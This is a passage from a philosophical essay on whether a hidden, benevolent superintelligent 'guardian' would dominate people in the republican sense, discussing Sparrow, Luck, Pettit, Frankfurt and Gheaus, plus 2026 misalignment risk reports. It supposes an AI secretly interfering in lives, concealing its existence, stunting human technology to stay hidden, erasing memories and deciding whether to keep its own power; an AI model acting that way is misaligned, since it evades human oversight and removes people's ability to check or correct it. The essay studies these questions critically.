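| Other people keep a limit in place | False while they keep it there | Whoever maintains the limit |

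A guardian without the means to do wrong would have to be much weaker than the one in this debate. A guardian that can stop a dangerous project by putting a discouraging paper in front of a reviewer can stop a harmless one just as easily. A machine that could only deflect asteroids couldn't threaten the biologist's career, but it also couldn't protect anyone from her pathogen.

If other people enforced the limit, such as engineers who could block the guardian's plans, the biologist would have some protection but would depend on those people. She and her fellow citizens would avoid this dependence only if they shared control of the limit, which they can't do without knowing about the guardian. The defenders' best hope is therefore a guardian whose own nature rules out wrongdoing.

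### Two statements by Sparrow

Sparrow supposes that people could somehow guarantee that a superintelligence would never turn against them. The machine would come into existence wanting to serve humanity's interests, and it would never want to change its motivations. Sparrow says this guarantee is "not sufficient" for human freedom, because the machine could still "eat" us if it wanted to. But he then says that people would keep their freedom if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

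These statements are hard to reconcile. Both machines have the means to harm people, and neither ever wants to. If people are unfree under the first because it could harm them if it wanted to, they seem to be unfree under the second for the same reason.

The best way to reconcile the statements is to distinguish never wanting something from being unable to want it. A man may live his whole life without wanting to leave his home town, even though he could have wanted to. The first machine keeps its goodwill only because it never chooses to alter it, while the second cannot choose to. Sparrow could then hold that an agent has the capacity to do something only if it has the means and could come to want to do it. Pettit's exception for phobias also supports this view, since he accepts that an inner obstacle can limit someone's power if it actually disables them.

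This makes Sparrow consistent, but he has to give up his stated reason for objecting to the first machine, which is that "it could if it wanted to". That is true of both machines, at least in the sense that both have the means. He has to say instead that the first machine could come to want to do wrong. That depends on what the guarantee rests on. If it rests only on an excellent forecast, the bad desire remains possible, and the machine is like any other guardian that is very unlikely to do wrong. If something in the machine rules the desire out, it is actually the second kind of machine. Sparrow says that the case pushes republican intuitions about liberty, and our understanding of free will and possibility, to their limits.

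### Would such a being still be an agent?

Sparrow also finds it unclear whether a machine with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be "genuinely" intelligent. The guardian's defenders might welcome this doubt, because only agents can dominate people. If the guardian weren't an agent, it could protect people without dominating them, as a sea wall does.

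A guardian that can't want to do wrong could still foresee pandemics and work out how to prevent them, which is enough to make it an agent by Pettit's definition. Sparrow's doubt that such a guardian is an agent depends on a more demanding definition, under which an agent must be able to form a wide range of desires, including bad ones.

Luck argues that this requirement is too strong. He hopes you are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, but this doesn't suggest that you are not an agent. Luck admits that this is only one desire and that Sparrow may have a much larger set in mind. So he uses the example of God, whom philosophers of religion often define as perfectly good and perfectly free. Such a God could not have any immoral or irrational desires, which is a very large set, yet people don't typically think this stops God from being an agent. If God can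 be an agent despite these limits, perhaps a superintelligence can too.

The comparison between God and a hardwired machine overlooks that their limits have different sources. In the account Luck borrows from Richard Swinburne, God's goodness follows from his other properties, because he knows which action is best and no irrational influence could stop him from doing it. A hardwired machine would be good because engineers made it so. Someone could accept that God is an agent and still suspect that the machine is only carrying out its makers' plan.

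Frankfurt gives reasons to resist this suspicion. David Hume claimed that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but says we would call anyone who had it crazy. We would worry almost as much about someone who decided to spare the world only after carefully weighing the two options. For Frankfurt, being rational includes being unable to make certain choices. By this standard, a guardian that considered enslaving humanity every morning and always decided against it would be less rational than one that found the idea unthinkable.

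Frankfurt also denies that a will is unfree because outside causes produced it. People don't design themselves, and he thinks causes outside their control can still leave them with the motives they want to have. So a guardian's goodwill could be its own even if the guardian was made in a laboratory. However, he is describing causes that are indifferent to the person's wishes, which engineers with a plan are not.

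People often admire this kind of inability. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* starts from the words attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand. I can do no other", and observes that nobody treats his inability to act otherwise as a deficit. It seems to add weight to his decision. According to *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, Frankfurt has even argued that a will with no limits on what it could care about would be too empty to be autonomous. That essay disagrees and argues that people can form autonomous cares without such limits. Luck's reply to Sparrow needs only the weaker claim that an agent can have limits of this kind, and that claim seems right.

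### Phobia and devotion

Frankfurt's account helps the guardian's defenders less with the question of power than with the question of agency. He distinguishes two kinds of necessity that can govern a person's will. Compulsions and addictions force people to act unwillingly, and he regards their power as external to the will. Love also constrains people, since they can't stop loving just by deciding to, but a wholehearted lover endorses the constraint. Frankfurt says the lover may be unable to resist it, "but it is his own power".

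If the guardian's inability to do wrong is like a phobia, it fits Pettit's exception. But the guardian might then want to do something and be unable to, just as someone with a fear of heights may want to see the view from a tower but be unable to climb it. The guardian would then have a reason to cure itself, and a superintelligence might be able to.

An inability to want to do wrong would be more stable if it came from something like devotion. Frankfurt's wholehearted lover cannot bring himself to take steps that would weaken his love. This kind of love doesn't require the loved one to return it or even know about it, so a guardian could be devoted to people who don't know it exists. But devotion is fully part of the guardian's own will, so it doesn't look like an outside restraint, and republicans don't accept a master's will as a check on the master.

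Devotion may still limit what the guardian can do. Pettit distrusted a master's convictions because weakness of will or malice might overcome them. If the guardian's devotion rules out both, that reason doesn't apply. A republican who insists that only external checks count would need another reason why being unable to will something matters less than being unable to carry it out. For wrongs that the guardian truly cannot will, the defenders seem to have the stronger argument.

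### What it could still want to do

This helps the guardian's defenders less than it appears to, because a guardian that can't want to do wrong can still want to interfere. It wanted to stop the biologist, and did, because it thought that was right. Its nature prevents it from interfering out of spite or greed, but not from interfering whenever it judges that to be justified.

The schoolteacher is in the same position when he moves house. The guardian couldn't block the move out of malice, but it could block it if it foresaw that he would infect his new neighbours and start an epidemic. It alone would decide whether the danger was great enough. So it is true that the guardian would stop him if it judged that best, and there are circumstances in which it could judge so. That power is unchecked even if the guardian never misuses it, so the schoolteacher still has a master.

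The defenders could extend the guardian's inability to cover all interference with the basic liberties. A guardian that found it unthinkable to meddle with anyone's job, home or friendships would leave the schoolteacher free in those respects, or as free as the villagers near a giant who couldn't bring herself to touch them. But it could no longer secretly end the biologist's project, and ruling out more kinds of interference would further reduce the protection it could offer.

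Good motives don't prevent mistakes either. If the biologist's work would have been safe under strict containment, the guardian wronged her without wanting to. Someone who cannot will what they believe to be wrong can still do wrong if their beliefs are mistaken. Frankfurt accepts that what some people care about may require them to destroy what others love, so a fanatic could find mercy as unthinkable as the constable finds robbery.

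Luck notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures" or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he recommended, and suggests that Pettit's intuition may conflict with Sparrow's. Luck allows that the remark may be merely rhetorical. Either way, Pettit was asking who could live up to a system designed to keep arbitrary will out of government. Incorruptible officials would serve such a system very well, but they would still work under laws and answer to citizens. Perfect motives don't make the guardian subject to laws or answerable to citizens.

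### The designers' past will

Suppose the guardian's designers made it incapable of wanting to do wrong and then died. A republican might object that people now live under the designers' past will when they should govern themselves.

Taken literally, this objection fails because domination requires an existing agent with the power to interfere, and the dead designers can't change their minds or interfere with anyone. Similarly, an architect who built a house without a back door limits what its later occupants can do but doesn't dominate them. Living designers who could rewrite the guardian's motives would dominate people, but through their present will.

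The objection is stronger when it is about what people can change. Citizens often live under a constitution written by people who are now dead, but they can amend it, argue about its meaning in court and, in the last resort, overthrow the government it set up. The guardian's power is not hostage to reason in Sparrow's sense, because even an excellent argument against its fixed idea of people's interests would change nothing.

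Sparrow warns that the guardian's idea of wrongdoing might come to differ from people's own. He compares the danger to Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, a machine that follows the goal its builders gave it and uses human beings as raw material. The difference could be much less extreme. Suppose the designers thought a long life was worth giving up almost any adventure. Two centuries later, many people want to explore dangerous places and accept that some of them will die. The guardian arranges for their ships to fail inspection. It has no wish to do what its designers considered wrong, and the explorers can't tell it that they disagree because it is hidden.

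Pettit's 1997 test already covers this case. In a passage that Sparrow quotes, the test refers to what people's interests require "according to their own judgements". Even if the guardian's design counts as forcing it to serve people's interests, the explorers' judgements play no part in that design.

A defender could respond that, instead of building in a view of the good life, the designers could make it unthinkable for the guardian to do anything that people had refused to allow. Its standard would then change as people changed their minds. The designers would be handing control to later generations, much as a constitution's framers do when they include a procedure for amending it. Someone would still have to decide how to count votes and protect minorities, but people could revise those rules too.

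For a republican, the most promising design is a guardian that cannot want to defy people's refusal. This comes close to giving people a check, because their refusal would stop the guardian every time. One might object that they would still depend on its will, since it would obey only because of its own nature. But they would lose control only if that nature changed.

A hidden guardian can't obey people's refusals, because people can't refuse to allow something they have never heard of. It would have to act on the refusals it predicts, so it would again be deciding for them what they would say. Making disobedience unthinkable for the guardian gives people control only if they know they can give it instructions.

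### Could anyone vouch for such a limit?

Sparrow doubts that people could impose limits of this kind on a superintelligence, even if such limits are possible. It would also be hard to confirm that they had succeeded. Frankfurt thinks that some limits on what people can will never change, such as our inability to pursue misery for its own sake, but that more personal ones do, since love "comes and it goes". People are also often wrong about what they could bring themselves to do, and a guardian that sincerely reported it could never harm anyone might be mistaken too.

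Developers can currently judge only how likely their models are to have bad motives, and even a low estimated risk is a much weaker claim than that a model couldn't want to do harm. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment, roughly bad motives that operate across many situations, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their propensities could change suddenly with scale. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low for its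 November models. But these models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the misalignment rating, though he complained that such assessments ultimately depend on impressions.

If people can be unfree under a master they don't know about, their freedom depends on the master's actual power rather than on what they know of it. A guardian that truly couldn't want to commit certain wrongs would lack the power to commit them, even if no one could prove it. But people deciding whether to build a guardian would have to rely on evidence. Unless they could distinguish an inability to want something from a long record of not wanting it, they would have good reason to keep their own check on the guardian.

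## Could a dominating guardian be worth accepting?

The guardian's defenders can also admit that it dominates people but argue that its protection is worth the domination. Republican theory doesn't rule this out, since republicans recognise other values besides non-domination.

Luck makes a reply of this kind by way of a comparison with God. He reduces Sparrow's case to three premises and a conclusion.

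1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If so, they ought not to want a master of any kind.
3. If they ought not to want a master, they ought not to want a friendly superintelligence.
4. So they ought not to want a friendly superintelligence.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the machine, and able to intervene in the world, even without ever having done so. Sparrow's reasons for thinking the machine would dominate people seem to apply to this God too. God's goodness doesn't give people a check on God's power, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, we should not want God to exist.

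Some atheists might accept that conclusion. But many people, including some who don't believe in God, would like God to exist, so they have to reject a premise. Luck suggests rejecting the first, at least if it means that we should want to be completely free.

This does less damage to Sparrow's argument than it appears to. Someone may hope that God exists because God would put right every injustice, and still think it a drawback to be wholly in God's power. Similarly, a woman who moves to another city for a job can still want to live near her friends. If premise 1 means only that freedom is one of the things worth wanting, the argument gives people a reason not to want a superintelligence, but other reasons could outweigh it. If it means that freedom outweighs everything else, it is much too strong, and we can see that without thinking about God. The weaker reading is enough for Sparrow,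 since he claims only that a concern for freedom provides "a strong reason" to avoid such a future.

Luck's second comparison is with a distant alien civilisation that could interfere in human choices whenever it liked, but is so benevolent and intelligent that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. That seems correct, but the wish would also rule out the aliens' own lives, which may be very good. A republican could be glad that the aliens exist and still prefer them to be too far away to interfere.

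### Two futures

Sparrow holds that people would keep their freedom only if a friendly superintelligence *could not* act against their interests. Luck asks whether anyone should want such a machine, and describes two futures.

In the first future, humanity uses such a machine to develop technologies that transform human life. People grow decadent and begin to fear that someone will take their luxuries away, so they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. The machine cannot stop them, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all sentient life. The second future is the same until just before the attack. This time the machine can act against people's interests when appropriate, and it steps in.

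Luck thinks the second future is better, although not better for humanity when judged by humanity's interests at the time. He concludes that we should want a superintelligence that never acts against our interests "for the wrong reasons".

It is hard to disagree about which future is better, but republicans already want laws that stop people from killing and enslaving others. The story does show that a check held only by humans would not protect the aliens, because the decadent humans would have used it to switch the machine off. This is a good reason to give the aliens some control over the machine too, but not to leave it unchecked, since the aliens would then have no protection if it came to agree with the humans about them.

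Luck's ideal, which he calls "optimal freedom", is that people should be as free as they can be under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Preventing a wrong isn't always enough to justify interference. If a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, Luck thinks others should leave the parent alone, because stopping the scolding isn't worth the loss of freedom. But someone should step in if the parent is about to burn the child with a cigarette as punishment. There will be borderline cases, though Luck expects a superintelligence to find fewer of them than we would.

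A dominator that follows this ideal gives people plenty of what Pettit calls latitude, but no more freedom in the republican sense, because a guardian that interferes half as often has just as much power as before. Luck rightly notes that non-domination comes in degrees for Pettit, but the degrees depend on how strong the dominator's power is and how many choices it covers. To make people freer in this sense, the guardian would have to give up some of its power, perhaps by making itself unable to interfere with the schoolteacher's job or his choir. A republican version of optimal freedom would therefore require the guardian to dominate people as little as its task allows.

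In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply that being "rightly dominated" is a highly problematic idea even if people understand how the superintelligence works, and more so if they don't. People under a hidden guardian are in the worse position, since they don't even know it exists. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone, and he says that developing one may well be very bad.

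### Parents and godparents

Luck also draws on family life to support optimal freedom. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, the philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020) argues that children can't be raised well without some domination. She counts power over someone as dominating if its holder could, with impunity, use it in ways that fail to serve that person's interests. She thinks this definition suits children better than one based on control, because young children lack the authority to control how adults care for them.

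Parents need some discretion because they make too many decisions about a child's day, often in a hurry, to justify every one, and many of these are also decisions about their own lives. Children also need intimacy with the people who raise them, and Gheaus thinks constant monitoring would destroy it. So children have an interest in being raised by people who could sometimes get away with acting against their interests. She regards this domination as regrettable but outweighed by the benefits to the child.

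This is a significant concession for a republican to make, and it supports Luck's claim that domination can be acceptable. But most of Gheaus's article criticises the power parents have now. She argues that republicans should accept only as much domination as children's interests require. She objects most to parents' right to keep other adults out of a child's life, because it gives them a monopoly of care. In *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, she says children have a right not to be subject to such monopolies. Her proposed reforms include compulsory early day care and secular godparents whom the parents could not dismiss. If things went badly at home, the child could turn to another adult who knew her well, and the adults would be more likely to notice one another's failures.

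A concealed guardian does badly by these standards. It has a monopoly on the protection it provides, and the biologist has no equivalent of a godparent to turn to. It also has no intimacy with anyone, so Gheaus's best reason for leaving parents unsupervised doesn't apply to it. It has a better claim to discretion, because preventing a disaster may require quick decisions. But firefighters make quick decisions too, and an inquiry can still review them afterwards.

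Children also grow up, and Gheaus thinks their choices deserve more protection as they become more capable of choosing. Gheaus also thinks a single carer's authority over them becomes more dominating with age. Good parents prepare for the day when their power ends, but the guardian has no reason to expect such a day and may even delay it. A guardian that holds back human technology to stay hidden, as Tegmark's protector god might, is like a parent who stunts a child's growth to remain in charge.

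A defender might say that adults are to a superintelligence as toddlers are to their parents, an argument Luck mentions but doesn't make. But parents have authority because a toddler can't feed himself or cross a road alone, not because they are cleverer. The schoolteacher has managed his own life for decades and could still do so if a superintelligence existed. The comparison works better for humanity as a whole, which may be about as good at handling engineered pathogens as a toddler is at handling traffic. That could justify firm control over what people do around such dangers, but not supervision of the rest of their lives.

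Gheaus also points out that even very bad parents usually serve a child's interests better than having no parents would, but this didn't make it right for Roman fathers to have the power of life and death over their children. By the same reasoning, the guardian's defenders have to show that no arrangement with less domination would protect people adequately, not just that people are better off with the guardian than with no protection.

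### Protecting people from one another

The guardian might also reduce domination, in addition to providing benefits other than freedom, such as safety from pandemics. Pettit lists many relationships in which one side may have unchecked power over the other, including those between spouses, between employers and employees, and between prison wardens and prisoners. A guardian could end much of this horizontal domination by blocking anyone who tried to abuse such power.

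Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which work whether or not anyone notices them. This comparison seems to favour keeping the guardian hidden. If an unnoticed law can protect people from domination, perhaps an unnoticed guardian can too.

A hidden guardian can, to some extent, protect people from being dominated by one another. Suppose it would reliably stop a boss from ruining an employee who had annoyed him. Then he can't ruin her at will, even if they both believe he can. But she will probably keep laughing at his jokes, because she doesn't know she is safe. She might not know about a law that protected her either, but she could look it up, or a friend could tell her.

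The more serious problem is that the guardian can withdraw its protection. Antibodies are part of the body they protect, so their protection doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. The guardian is more like a doctor who secretly puts medicine in a village's water every morning. The villagers never catch the disease, so they seem immune, but they will fall ill if she changes her mind.

Defenders could object that laws also depend on people's decisions, since police officers can refuse to enforce them and parliaments can repeal them. This is true, and a law that a king could suspend whenever he liked would be no better than the doctor's medicine. Republicans think law can be different when the people it protects share control of it, so that nobody can withdraw the protection at will. The antibodies comparison shows that protection can work without being noticed, but not that it makes people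 free if it lasts only as long as the protector pleases.

The guardian could do something closer to immunising people. It might destroy the last samples of a dangerous virus, or quietly help a good employment law through parliament, and then give up its power to interfere. People would then owe their safety to it without depending on it, but it would no longer be a guardian.

Whether a guardian that stays reduces domination overall depends on how we count it. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults who share control of their government. Gaps in the law leave 200 of them in the power of a husband, a boss or a landlord, and 40 of the 200 suffer a serious wrong each year. The town could reform its laws to close half the gaps, or a hidden guardian could prevent all these wrongs.

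| | As things are | Reformed laws | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in another person's power | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Adults in the unchecked power of whatever governs them | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Adults seriously wronged each year | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Someone who wants to prevent as many wrongs as possible should choose the guardian, but a republican who wants as few people as possible to have a master should choose the reforms. That republican should prefer even the present situation to the guardian, because the guardian removes the masters of 200 people but becomes the master of 1,000.

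The 200 might reasonably disagree, since they would exchange a bad master for a good one. A woman whose husband beats her may not be much impressed by the argument that her neighbours would lose their independence. Republicans can say that the guardian would have power over far more of her life than her husband does, but this is unlikely to be her main concern. Their better answer is that she is entitled to protection that nobody can withdraw at will, and that if the town could provide it and doesn't, her complaint is against the town.

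The count also changes if a dictator already has all 1,000 people in his power. A guardian that removed him would leave the same number of people under an unchecked ruler but would rule them much better. A republican could prefer the guardian to the dictator without giving up their concern for freedom. But the guardian could also remove the dictator and let people govern themselves, which would be better still.

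### A bargain that nobody knows about

Sparrow doesn't deny that there might be circumstances in which "we should agree to become AI's pet", but he says we should see this prospect as a "threat rather than promise". Because we would lose our freedom, he thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

A concealed guardian might provide spectacular benefits, but people can't *agree* to a bargain they have never heard of. They also can't ask for better terms or end it when it stops being worthwhile. (The guardian may predict that they would agree, but it would then be deciding for them again.)

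Agreement matters even where nobody expects domination to disappear. Gheaus points out that adults who love someone give that person some power to hurt them with impunity. She thinks this can be permissible, though regrettable, partly because adults can choose whether to put up with it and can leave, even if leaving is very painful. The schoolteacher never chose to have a guardian and cannot leave it.

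People could perhaps accept the bargain openly and then have the guardian erase their memories of it, as Tegmark's protector god might. If everyone had voted for this knowing the full plan, their consent would be real. But they couldn't change their minds later, because they wouldn't remember deciding anything. It would be as if Andrea had given Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard for good and then forgotten that she owned a cupboard. Later generations would be worse placed, because they would never have agreed at all.

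### How bad would the alternative have to be?

Luck compares developing a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Normally the best outcome is a safe arrival, so people accept a small risk of a crash. But if the best outcome were a hijacking in which everybody got off safely after a traumatic few days, boarding would be a bad idea whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, they can refuse to build one without calculating the odds of a catastrophe. Luck adds in a footnote that this assumes the other options are no worse. If the airport were on fire, the hijacked plane might be the better choice.

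Neither Luck nor Sparrow says how large the fire would have to be to justify accepting a dominating guardian. Road deaths are probably not enough. Governments could prevent many of these deaths by lowering and strictly enforcing speed limits, but voters often resist this. They may be mistaken, but few people would think it worth accepting a permanent hidden master to correct the mistake.

If the only choice were between the guardian and a pandemic that would kill ten million people, many republicans would presumably choose the guardian. But a being this capable could probably prevent the pandemic without ruling anyone, by sending an anonymous warning to a few health agencies. Even a very large benefit doesn't justify domination that isn't needed to achieve it.

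The republican objection is hardest to sustain when only a concealed guardian with unchecked power could prevent a catastrophe that would leave no free people at all, such as human extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny. Without the guardian, people would soon be dead or have a far worse master. They would still be unfree under the guardian, but a republican would have little reason to refuse it, because refusing would not preserve anyone's freedom for long.

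Catastrophes are rarely certain, so the odds matter too. If the yearly chance of extinction without the guardian were one in a thousand, the chance over a century would be about 10%, and many people might accept a master to remove that risk. If the yearly chance were one in a million, it would be about 0.01% over a century, and refusing would be much more reasonable. Republican theory doesn't determine where between these figures the risk becomes high enough to justify accepting a master, because that depends on how much freedom matters compared with survival.

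It would be harder to show that the guardian had to be hidden. The danger of spreading instructions for a pathogen is a reason to hide the instructions, but not the guardian's existence. A better reason might be that governments that discovered the guardian would attack it or race to build rivals, and so cause the catastrophe themselves. This could be true, but only the guardian would be in a position to judge, and it would be deciding whether to keep its own power.

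Even a real emergency would justify only the power needed to deal with it. If the danger came from a single crisis, the guardian should give up its rule when the crisis was over. If the danger were permanent, the guardian might need a lasting power to stop research like the biologist's, but it would still have to give up any power over the schoolteacher that it didn't need.
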